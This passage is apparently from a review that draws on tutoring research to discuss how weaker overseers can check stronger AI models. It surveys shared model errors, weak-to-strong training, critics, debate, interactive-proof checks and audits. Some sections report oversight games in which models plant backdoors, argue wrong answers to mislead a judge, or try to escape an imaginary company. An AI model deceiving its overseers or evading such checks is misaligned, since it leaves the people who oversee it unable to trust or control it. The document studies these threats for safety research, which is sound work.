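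If the designers fit the slip and guess rates to this grader's marks, the method partly corrects for the grader's mistakes. The fitted slip rate will be 34% and the guess rate 38%, and the estimates of what pupils know will be sound. But these rates will include the grader's mistakes as well as the pupils' own, so the pupils will look much more careless than they are.

All this depends on the grader's errors being random, because more marks don't correct an error that the grader always makes. The imaginary subtraction tutor is wrong whenever a problem requires borrowing. A pupil who borrows perfectly is therefore marked wrong every time, the estimate settles at about 0.17, and the program keeps setting borrowing exercises until it runs out.

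### When tutor and learner share their errors

In the example of the 100 questions, the tutor caught most of the learner's errors because the two went wrong independently. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what happens when they don't. If the tutor's error rate is p₁, the learner's is p₂ and the correlation between their errors is r, then the probability that both are wrong is

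p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues apply this formula to false claims that two models both accept, but it also works for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same. If the tutor is wrong 30% of the time and the learner 10%, the probability that both are wrong is 0.03 + 0.137r, where r is the correlation between their errors. The correlation cannot be higher than 0.51, because at that point the tutor shares all of the learner's errors.

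| Correlation between errors | Questions they disagree on | Learner right when they disagree | Learner right when they agree | Learner's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 79% | 95% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 87% | 91% | 36% |
| 0.39 | 23% | 93% | 89% | 16% |
| 0.51 | 20% | 100% | 88% | 0% |

Above a correlation of about 0.33, the learner is less likely to be right when the tutor agrees than when the tutor objects. At 0.39, the learner is right 89% of the time when the tutor agrees and 93% when the tutor objects. An expert who checked only the disagreements would look at 23% of the questions and find 16% of the errors, which is worse than checking at random.

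The two middle values come from measurements on language models. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models with downloadable weights judge the same true and false claims. After allowing for the models' tendency to say yes, they found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors, and both models in a pair accepted 13% of the false claims. The 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. But those nine models had similar error rates, and a weak overseer may share fewer errors with a much stronger model.

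Kohli also calculated that the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, by dividing nine by 1 + (9 − 1) × 0.39. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been almost certain to be right. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best member scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. The right answers were the majority opinions of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

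Questions about law have firmer answers, but models share errors there too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a still higher correlation, 0.77, between three models' forecasting errors. This figure is hard to compare with the others because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even excellent forecasters working separately would have correlated errors. The contrast with human forecasters, whose errors had correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 in an earlier study, is more informative than the 0.77 alone, but that study used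 different questions.

More capable models appear to make more similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in the same band from other developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate bands, even after subtracting the overlap expected from accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in other data. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they have no publicly known connection.

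Shared errors also bias a model that marks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without an answer key, and each gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

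Choosing an overseer from a different developer helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues also used simple classifiers, called probes, to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Accuracy mattered more, since probes shared fewer errors than the models' written answers did because they made fewer errors, not because their errors were more independent. Even so, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the better one's mistakes.

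The researchers then tried to pick out the false claims that two probes had both accepted. A detector trained to do this worked fairly well on familiar kinds of claim, but using more accurate probes worked better, which is discouraging for an overseer that is itself weak.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns models checking other models. People learn from different experience, so their errors may overlap less with a model's. But if a model has learned a popular misconception from human writing, many of its overseers will have the same misconception.

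### Less expert human tutors

Little educational research covers tutors who know less than their pupils, because schools rarely pair people this way. There is some evidence on tutors who know only a little more.

In *Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment*, Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2010) had 22 biology students each teach a seventh-grader about the circulatory system. Before the lesson, the tutors averaged 64% on an 18-question test. Afterward, they predicted how their pupil would answer 25 multiple-choice questions, and 43% of their predictions were correct. Tutors who knew more biology predicted better (a correlation of 0.47) and drew their pupil's idea of the blood's path more accurately (0.48). The tutors' beliefs about how people learn made no significant difference.

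This fits the later comparison in which experienced teachers judged pupils no better than university students who knew about as much biology. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than teaching experience. But with only 22 pairs, the true correlations could be anywhere from close to zero to about 0.7. The better-informed tutors may also have only seemed to judge their pupils better. Tutors in this study tended to assume that their pupils had understood, crediting 82% of them with a correct picture of the circulation when only 36% had one. If the better-informed tutors taught better, their pupils gave more right answers, and a tutor who expects right answers would then seem accurate. The same problem affects the study's finding that pupils learned more when their tutors judged them accurately (0.59).

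In problem-based learning, a tutor guides a group of students through a problem instead of lecturing. According to Herppich and colleagues, a 1993 study by Schmidt and colleagues found that here, too, tutors with more subject knowledge were generally more effective. Schmidt's team thought this was because these tutors helped students more with the content. The study did not examine whether they were better at judging what students knew.

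Peer tutoring looks more promising for the weaker party. Reviews have found that pupils with some training can teach one another successfully and learn from the teaching themselves. *The Influence of the Tutee in Learning by Peer Tutoring* (Roscoe and Chi, 2004) studied undergraduates who knew little about the eye. Seven of them read a short text on it for half an hour and, in a later session, taught another student who had not seen the text. On a test of definitions, the tutors averaged 33.0 correct ideas and their students 27.5. On harder questions, the averages were 28.0 and 25.4. A tutor who is barely ahead of the student can evidently pass on most of what they learned from a text.

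The students also helped their tutors, which is the closest of these results to a weaker overseer improving a stronger model. Ten other tutors taught the same material to a video camera and scored lower than those with a live student, with 21.3 on definitions and 20.2 on the harder questions, though the second difference was not statistically significant. Tutors with a live student stopped to sort out their own confusion an average of 3.7 times per session, compared with 0.4 times for those facing the camera.

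Good questions from students seemed to cause much of this. One tutor explained that the eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, and the student asked how that affects vision. The answer wasn't in the text, so the tutor had to work out that light falling on that spot goes unseen, and compared it to the blind spot in a car mirror. Tutors commented on their own understanding in 48% of their replies to questions that went beyond the text, and in 21% of their replies to simpler questions.

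An overseer can ask a model questions of this kind without knowing the answers. But seven pairs is a very small sample, and in the larger study that included them, students who explained the text to themselves learned more than those who taught it to others. The questions prompted the tutors to look for errors, but the researchers could judge whether the new explanation was right only because they knew how the eye works.

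### The coach and the stopwatch

Sport seems to offer a counterexample. Many coaches help athletes who are far better than the coaches ever were. A swimming coach might suggest a later breath, have the swimmer try it over several lengths, and compare the times. The coach can help even if most of the suggestions are useless and the coach is wrong about why the others work, because the swimmer keeps only the changes that improve the times.

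The stopwatch makes this possible. Without it, the coach would have to judge by eye whether the swimmer had improved, and might keep several harmful changes for each good one. The coach can test each suggestion by timing the swimmer, much as automated agents can repair a model's behaviour with a wrong diagnosis if they have a reliable measurement. However, the stopwatch measures only speed. A banned drug can also improve a swimmer's times, and the times won't reveal a shoulder injury that will take a year to develop.

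A coach who swims more slowly than the athlete may still know more about what good swimming looks like. Judging and performing are separate abilities even in arithmetic. Ohlsson (2015), in *Constraint-Based Modeling*, recalls studies in which children correctly judged whether someone else had done a procedure properly, then made mistakes when they tried it themselves. A weaker performer is therefore not necessarily a weaker judge, but an overseer of AI may be weaker than the model at both performing and judging.

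### Checking rules instead of solutions

Ohlsson built a theory of tutoring on this difference between judging and performing. Pupils who take the smaller digit from the larger in each column will calculate 324 − 65 as 341. You can see that this is impossible without knowing the right answer, because taking something away from 324 cannot leave more than 324. Ohlsson calls a piece of knowledge like this a constraint.

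A constraint has a relevance condition, which determines when it applies, and a satisfaction condition, which must then be true. One of Ohlsson's examples is that if you are driving in New Zealand, you had better be on the left side of the road. In an algebra example, a pupil adds x/d₁ and y/d₂ and writes (x + y)/d. The constraint applies to any answer of that form, and it requires d, d₁ and d₂ to be equal. The tutor looks for constraints whose relevance condition fits the pupil's work, then checks whether the work also meets the satisfaction condition. If it doesn't, the pupil has made a mistake, and the tutor explains the constraint.

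Constraint-based tutors therefore need neither a bug library nor a program that can solve the problems. They are useful for tasks with many good solutions and no fixed procedure, such as designing a database. They let a student solve a problem in any way that breaks no rule, which seems ideal for a learner who may know better methods than the tutor.

In practice, constraint-based tutors need more knowledge than this suggests. SQL-Tutor, the first of them, cannot solve its own problems, so whoever writes a problem must also supply one correct solution, as Mitrovic and Ohlsson (2015) explain in *Implementing CBM*. Some of its more than 700 constraints check only the grammar of the query language. Others compare the student's query with the stored solution and recognise different ways of writing the same thing, so the tutor does not need to know every solution.

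A constraint-based tutor also misses any error that breaks none of its rules. The rule that subtraction makes numbers smaller catches 341, but 61 passes as the answer to 83 − 24. In *A Comparison of Model-Tracing and Constraint-Based Intelligent Tutoring Paradigms*, Kodaganallur, Weitz and Rosenthal describe a short trial of SQL-Tutor. The tutor accepted a query with OR where the question required AND, and another that joined two tables on the wrong field. It also rejected a query that they, as experienced database teachers, considered correct. Ohlsson leaves open how designers can tell whether a set of constraints is complete, or how complete it has to be.

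In Ohlsson's theory, the tutor still needs superior knowledge, because it helps by noticing violations that the learner misses, and for this it must have more constraints than the learner. This is a weaker requirement than being better at the task. The imaginary subtraction tutor could meet it with one more constraint, that the answer plus the number taken away must equal the starting number. The pupil's 59 passes because 59 + 24 = 83, while the tutor's own 61 fails because 61 + 24 = 85. A program that can add but not borrow could check every subtraction this way and detect that its own method was wrong.

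### Where independent checks exist

Checks like this work because they don't rely on the method that produced the answer. Putting X = 12.88 back into 8500 − 250X gives 5,280, whoever solved the equation and however they did it. Multiplying two numbers shows whether they are factors of a third, even if finding them took years. An overseer can also time a program to see whether it is faster, or compare a weather forecast with the weather that follows.

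Computer-checked proof extends this to tasks that very few people could do themselves. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. To trust a computer-checked proof of it, an overseer only needs to understand that claim and confirm that the formal statement matches it. This is harder when a theorem uses unfamiliar definitions, because the overseer must understand those too.

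If a proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true, but a rejected proof may need only a small repair. A set of constraints gives the opposite kind of assurance, since a solution that breaks a sound constraint is wrong, but one that breaks none may still be wrong. Most software tests are like constraints in this way.

Logical consistency is a similar check that needs no expert. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that answers yes to both has made a mistake, which anyone can see without knowing which number is larger. If two models both do this, they have accepted the same false claim. The researchers prove that, without further assumptions, unlabelled answers cannot guarantee any more shared errors than these double contradictions reveal. On three of the datasets, with the models' tendency to say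 yes removed, the contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models' written answers both accepted. In many of the remaining cases, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Those answers are consistent, so the check cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

Many of the tasks people would most want help with have no such check, such as deciding whether a policy is wise, whether a line of research is worth pursuing, or whether a new AI system is safe to release. The answer may be just yes or no, which gives a weaker overseer almost nothing to examine. Kodaganallur and colleagues had this problem with their statistics tutor, where every exercise ends with a sentence that either rejects a hypothesis or does not reject it. They had to make students enter intermediate results so that the tutor's constraints had something to apply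 to. An overseer can likewise demand the calculations and evidence behind a verdict and check what it can, but it may still be unable to check the judgement that connects them.

The overseer still needs trustworthy answers from somewhere else to make that judgement. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues of a limit on how far a model can replace those answers. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, the evaluation still needs at least half as many answers with known labels as it would need without the judge, even if the judge's verdicts are statistically corrected.

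## What weaker overseers have achieved in experiments

Researchers have tried several ways for a weaker overseer to teach or judge a stronger learner, and many of the results look encouraging. But most of these experiments had a source of right answers. In some, the learner was reading a correct textbook, and in others the researchers used an answer key to decide which of the overseer's comments to keep. People overseeing a model on an unsolved problem will have neither a correct textbook nor an answer key.

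Some methods only require the overseer to prompt the learner to think again, while others require the overseer to label answers, criticise them, or question the learner and reach a verdict.

### Prompting without explaining

*Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) tested how much pupils learn from tutors who do little more than ask questions such as "What do you think?" or "Could you put this in your own words?". These prompts are content-free, meaning they contain no information about the subject, so anyone can use them without knowing it. The set-up was the one from Jeong and colleagues' study of diagnosis, in which 11 tutors each taught one eighth-grader freely and, a week later, only prompted another. The researchers gave the tutors a list of prompts to use, and both groups of pupils read the same 86-sentence text on the circulatory system.

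The tutors largely did as they were told. They made an average of 7 explanatory statements per session, compared with 327 when they taught freely, and their pupils talked nearly twice as much. Both kinds of session lasted about 1.8 hours. The pupils' scores on the final test were similar:

| Pupils | Easiest questions | Next level | Inference questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught freely | 64% | 45% | 35% | 31% |
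| Prompted | 65% | 46% | 33% | 41% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though with 11 pupils in each group the experiment could have missed a real difference. The tutors also had an extra week of practice by the time they prompted.

The explanations did have some effect. In nine of the free sessions, the tutor gave away the answers to some test questions. Those pupils earned 75% of the available points on these questions, compared with 44% for the same tutors' prompted pupils. Since the two groups' overall scores were about equal, the prompted pupils must have done better on the other questions, where they had to work out the answers themselves.

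These tutors knew the subject, so this result does not show that an overseer can help without knowing it. When they were free to explain, 46% of their explanatory statements added information that was not in the text. They also used their knowledge when prompting. Only 27% of their prompts were content-free, and most of the others built on what the pupil had just said, to make it more complete or correct.

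A 1994 experiment described by Chi and colleagues gives better evidence on content-free prompts. One person gave mostly such prompts to 14 pupils as they read a nearly identical text, while ten other pupils read the text twice by themselves. The prompted pupils scored 0.37 standard deviations higher, with the largest differences on the harder questions.

A tutor who contributes almost no information can still help, at least when the pupil has a correct text to learn from. An overseer can prompt a model in the same way, but won't know whether the revised answer is right.

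### Labels from a weaker model

Labelling asks more of the overseer, who has to answer the questions. The standard experiment comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human overseer. It has three stages:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, which then labels a new set of questions and makes some mistakes.
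2. Train a large model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do. Its score is the ceiling.

The researchers then calculate what they call the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points, or 50% of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, mistakes included, would recover 0%.

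A student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from ordinary text. The supervisor's labels only have to show the student which of its existing skills to use, and labels with some mistakes can do that.

How well this worked depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 supplied the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only a little weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10%. This is discouraging because developers use models trained on that task to grade other models.

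Burns and colleagues improved the results on language questions by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, but it didn't help on every task.

Without this change, students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, and did so more as training went on. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap. But the researchers had to compare the student's answers with the correct ones to find that moment, which they call cheating. They also used correct labels to train the supervisor, measure the ceiling and compare methods during development, though they left GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of those comparisons.

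In tutoring terms, the student models received feedback on their answers from an answer key with mistakes in it. Their training text contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, so the labels only had to bring out an ability that the text had already demonstrated. Future models may lack this advantage on tasks that no person can do, because nobody has written examples of those tasks done well.

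### A score that can hide a loss

The formula leaves out how well the student did before training. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, report a case where this matters. They trained a mathematics model with seven billion weights on full solutions from much smaller teachers. They used the same model trained by reward as the ceiling. The table gives scores on a set of mathematics problems.

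| Student's training | Score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | – |
| All solutions from a teacher that scores 32.2% | 52.0% | 41% |
| Only that teacher's solutions with right answers | 69.2% | 77% |
| All solutions from a teacher that scores 59.0% | 71.2% | 58% |
| Only that teacher's solutions with right answers | 79.0% | 94% |
| Training by reward (the ceiling) | 80.2% | – |

Training on all the weakest teacher's solutions lowered the student's score by eight points, yet by the formula the student recovered 41% of the gap. This is because the formula compares the student with its teacher, whom it still greatly outperformed, and leaves out the student's own score before training. An evaluation of a school tutor could miss a similar loss if students weren't tested before the lessons.

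Keeping only the solutions with right answers turned the loss into a gain of nine points, but this required an answer key. The other teacher scored slightly below the student, and nobody checked its solutions, yet the student gained 11 points. Yuan and colleagues found that a teacher's skill at setting out its reasoning mattered more than its size or the accuracy of its answers. The student may have learned to work through problems at length, much as a pupil can learn a method from a worked example that contains a slip. However, the teachers had learned to reason this way through rewards for right answers, so their earlier training had also relied on an answer key.

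### When more labels make things worse

An overseer can make up for unreliable labels by supplying more of them when estimating what a learner knows, provided the errors are random. This may not work when training a learner on the labels, because the learner can learn the errors too.

Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a very simple case mathematically. The teacher and student are both linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The teacher learns from noisy data and then labels new examples, and the student learns only from those labels. The student can become more accurate than the teacher even though it has no advantage in size or training method.

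The student outperforms its teacher only if it has enough labels to learn the main pattern but too few to copy every error. With more labels, it can reproduce the teacher exactly, including whatever the teacher wrongly learned from noise. For some kinds of data, the student does better than the teacher in two separate ranges of label counts and worse in the gap between them. If the student is larger than the teacher, extra labels can be harmless or even helpful, but only when the student's size limits how much it can copy.

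Language models are far more complicated than this, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar pattern in them. Beyond a certain point, more labels from the weaker model eliminated the stronger model's advantage.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues in which strong models behaved as intended on questions that the weak supervisor understood, but not on questions that it didn't. This failure would be hard to notice, because a supervisor that tested the model on familiar questions would conclude that the training had worked.

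### Critiques from a weaker model

A critic can help without knowing the correct answer, by pointing out that the reasoning is incomplete or that the proposed answer ignores one of the conditions. Jin and colleagues tested whether a weak model could do this for a stronger one. The strong model answered a question, the weak model wrote a critique of the answer, and the strong model then revised it. Neither model had access to the correct answer.

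| Test | Strong model alone | With a weak critic |
|---|---|---|
| 60 competition mathematics problems | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Advanced science questions | 50.5% | 52.0% |

The critic scored only 40.0% on the mathematics problems by itself. The improvement from 71.7% to 75.0% on those problems is just two problems, and the improvement on the science questions is about three out of 198, so both could easily be luck. The gain in following instructions is much larger. That test gives the model explicit requirements, such as a minimum number of words, and a critic can notice that an answer is too short without being able to write a better one.

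The researchers also let the strong model try each question 16 times and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. On the science questions, the strong model solved 83.8% without the critic and 90.4% with it. This measure favors a model whose answers vary. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would score about 99%. The critic may have raised the score simply by making the strong model's answers vary more.

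Jin and colleagues tested whether the quality of the critiques mattered by reusing ones that had led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The model received these critiques on all its attempts at the same question. On the science questions, its score after 16 attempts fell to 83.3%, which removed the whole benefit. On the instruction test, it still scored 88.0% with these critiques, compared with 77.8% without a critic and 90.8% with ordinary critiques. Most of the gain on that test may therefore have come from reading the instructions a second time.

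Jin and colleagues compared revised answers with fresh attempts, so their results cannot separate the effect of the critic from the effect of revising. They could have separated the two by also having the strong model revise its answers without a critique, or with one it had written itself.

*RefCritic* (2025) comes closest to the missing control. It compared using a critic with 14 billion weights to help larger models on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition with letting those models criticise themselves. Self-criticism did little, and sometimes made the results worse than a majority vote among a model's own answers. With 32 answers to each problem, the smaller critic raised the score of one strong model, QwQ, by 1.5 percentage points over the majority vote and by 1.1 points over self-criticism. This suggests that a separate critic can help more than having a model check its own answers.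 But the effect is small, and the developers had trained the critic specifically for this task, so it may not have been a worse judge of mathematics than the larger models it helped.

### Critiques that match typical mistakes

*CritICL* (2026) is closer to the bug libraries of early tutoring systems. It collects a small model's typical mistakes, along with critiques of them. When a stronger model gets a new question, the program finds the critiques that match the mistakes a small model would probably make on it and adds them to the prompt.

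The controls are good. One shuffled the labels, so the strong model saw the same kind of critiques but they no longer matched the question. Others gave the strong model general critiques, correct worked examples, or the small model's wrong answers without any critique. All of these helped less than the matched critiques. Most of the experiments on diagnosis with human pupils lacked such controls.

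This supports the idea that addressing the particular mistake helps. It provides less evidence about weak overseers, because the small model contributed only its mistakes. Another model wrote the critiques, and the program needed questions with known answers to find the mistakes.

### Training on critiques

A critique given while a model is in use improves only the answer it addresses. To make the improvement last, Jin and colleagues trained the strong model to give, without a critique, the answer it would have given with one. In each round, the strong model answers the training questions, the weak critic comments, and the strong model revises. The training program then discards the unhelpful critiques and adjusts the strong model's weights using the rest.

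The program decides which critiques to keep by checking whether the revised answer is correct. This filter needs reliable labels, although Jin and colleagues present the method as suitable for tasks where such labels may not exist. Without the filter, the strong model would also learn from the critic's bad advice. Jin and colleagues do not report how well the method works without the filter, or how the method compares with ordinary training by reward that uses the same correct answers.

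The gains were moderate. The average score on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. The average on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the sixth round, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth and last. As in the experiments with weak labels, an overseer without an answer key would not have known when to stop.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) reports a larger gain, but with more help from the answer key. Training a model on improved solutions written by a less capable version of itself raised its average score by 12.3 percentage points. The critiques that guided the weaker version included the right answers, so it did not know less than the stronger one about those particular problems.

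### Consultancy and debate

Sometimes an overseer only wants to know whether to believe a model and doesn't need to improve it. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer, and a weaker judge questions that model before deciding. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers to the judge, and each can point out flaws in the other's case.

On the earlier physics question about the collision between a truck and a car, a consultant might argue that the car experiences the greater force because it suffers more damage. A judge who knows little physics may find this convincing and not know what to ask next. In a debate, the other model would reply that the forces are equal and that the car suffers more damage because it is lighter. The judge then has two explanations to compare.

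Consultancy resembles a tutor questioning a pupil, except that the pupil may be trying to mislead the tutor. Debate somewhat resembles a refutation text, which sets a false belief beside the correct one. But readers of a refutation text are told which belief is correct, while the judge of a debate has to work it out.

In the usual experiment, the researchers know the right answer and assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, review three such studies, from 2023 and 2024, with people or language models as judges. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. In the consultancies with human judges, many errors happened because the consultant hid relevant evidence, which an opposing debater would have had a reason to bring up.

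This advantage depends on the two models really opposing each other. The judge would lose it if both models preferred the same wrong answer or cooperated to deceive the judge. A false argument may also be easier to make persuasive than a true one, particularly if the true one is technical.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight gets harder as the other side becomes more capable. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it:

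- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In debate, a judge tries to pick the debater who is right.
- In the backdoor game, the overseer inspects a computer program for hidden code that makes it give a wrong output on a chosen input.
- In the wargame, the overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping from an imaginary company, and another model decides what happens.

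The researchers measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess that predicts who will win. If the opponent's rating is E_H and the overseer's is E_G, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, the chance is 50%. An overseer rated 400 points below the opponent wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Each model had a general rating, based on how people rated its answers on a public website, and separate ratings for its play as overseer and as opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to show how skill at each game rises with general ability. From these lines they calculated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points above it in general ability:

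| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

The much higher figure for debate isn't directly comparable with the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while an overseer who played the other games at random would almost never win.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, which makes the gap at each step smaller. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each have only a 64% chance overall, though that is still better than one large step with a 50% chance. The calculation used the number of steps that gave the best result, which was a single step in games that strongly favoured the opponent.

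All four figures are predictions from the fitted lines, not measurements, and they assume that the lines stay straight. The researchers told the models to play deceivers, and a real attempt to deceive might look quite different. In debate and the backdoor game, the researchers could score the overseer because they already knew the truth.

Some patterns behind the estimates are more encouraging. In debates on one set of questions, more capable models were better judges but no more successful as debaters, so improving the judge should help. In the backdoor game, more capable models produced more working backdoors, but overseers caught these about as often as they caught working backdoors from weaker models. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which extra capability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

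### Checks within the overseer's reach

A good speaker can still sway the judge in a debate. Zhang and colleagues propose that the overseer should count only checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. The idea comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier tests the claims of a much more powerful prover. The overseer chooses the checks, the model supplies the details they need, and the overseer accepts the claim only after it passes enough of them.

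For example, suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. The overseer can check the answer without repeating the whole multiplication by hand, which would be slow and error-prone. The overseer writes down a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second table and then by the first, multiplies the original column by the model's answer, and compares the two results. If the model's answer is wrong, the results will differ at least half the time. A wrong answer therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such checks, each with a new random column, if the overseer makes no mistakes.

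People make mistakes, so each additional check is another chance to reject a true claim. Zhang and colleagues calculate the trade-off for assumed rates of human error. In their example, a person doing five short checks would accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time, compared with 6.2% for a person redoing the multiplication. The person doing the short checks would accept a right answer at least 91% of the time, compared with 94%.

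Random checks are less useful when an error could be in only one of many places. A conference schedule might have to meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If it breaks just one of them, a random check has a 1% chance of testing that requirement. Zhang and colleagues find that an overseer who carries out 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 random checks to pass before the risk of accepting a bad schedule fell to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, with the same rate of mistakes, would miss the problem 1% of the time.

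These checks resemble constraint-based tutoring. They don't need an answer key, but somebody has to supply a complete list of requirements and reliable records to check against.

Zhang and colleagues have tested the procedure only in simulations, not with people. In these, one language model questioned another about its answer to an exam question and then accepted or rejected the answer. The table shows how often the questioner accepted the other model's first answer unchanged. Humanity's Last Exam is the harder of the two tests.

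| Questioner and answerer | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Advanced science | 67% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% |

On the science questions, Haiku's acceptance of an answer was good evidence that the answer was right. It was no evidence on the harder exam, where Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Gemini did better on that exam, but it was questioning a different model. In another test, Sonnet deliberately defended a wrong answer to each of the 198 science questions. Haiku accepted 12 of these answers, or 18 when Sonnet was told that it was facing a smaller model, a difference that could be due to chance.

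The questioners chose their own questions instead of following the procedure with known detection rates. So the simulations show how well ordinary questioning works between models, but they don't test the mathematical guarantees.

### Examining the people in charge

All these methods assume that somebody is paying attention. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to make sure of this in companies where AI does much of the research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, they have to explain, without help from AI, how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail. If they can't, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can.

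The auditors could examine a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If the responsible people would fail on a quarter of all pieces of work, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, it would take 90 audits for the same chance.

No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues offer evidence of the problem but not of the remedy. In open-source AI projects, they counted the comments that human reviewers made per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, this rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for code with signs of AI use and to 46% for other code. People may be reading the code less carefully, though the number of comments is only a rough measure of how well they understand it.

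An audit is like a tutor replacing "Do you understand?" with questions that require an answer. The auditors must be experts in the subject, so when no person understands the work, an audit can only reveal that nobody does. Experts can also misjudge what other people know, as tutors do when they assume that a pupil shares their understanding. Under the proposal, auditors restate each answer in their own words to confirm that they have understood it. A well-prepared auditor could easily turn a vague answer into a good one that way, much as tutors finish their pupils' sentences.
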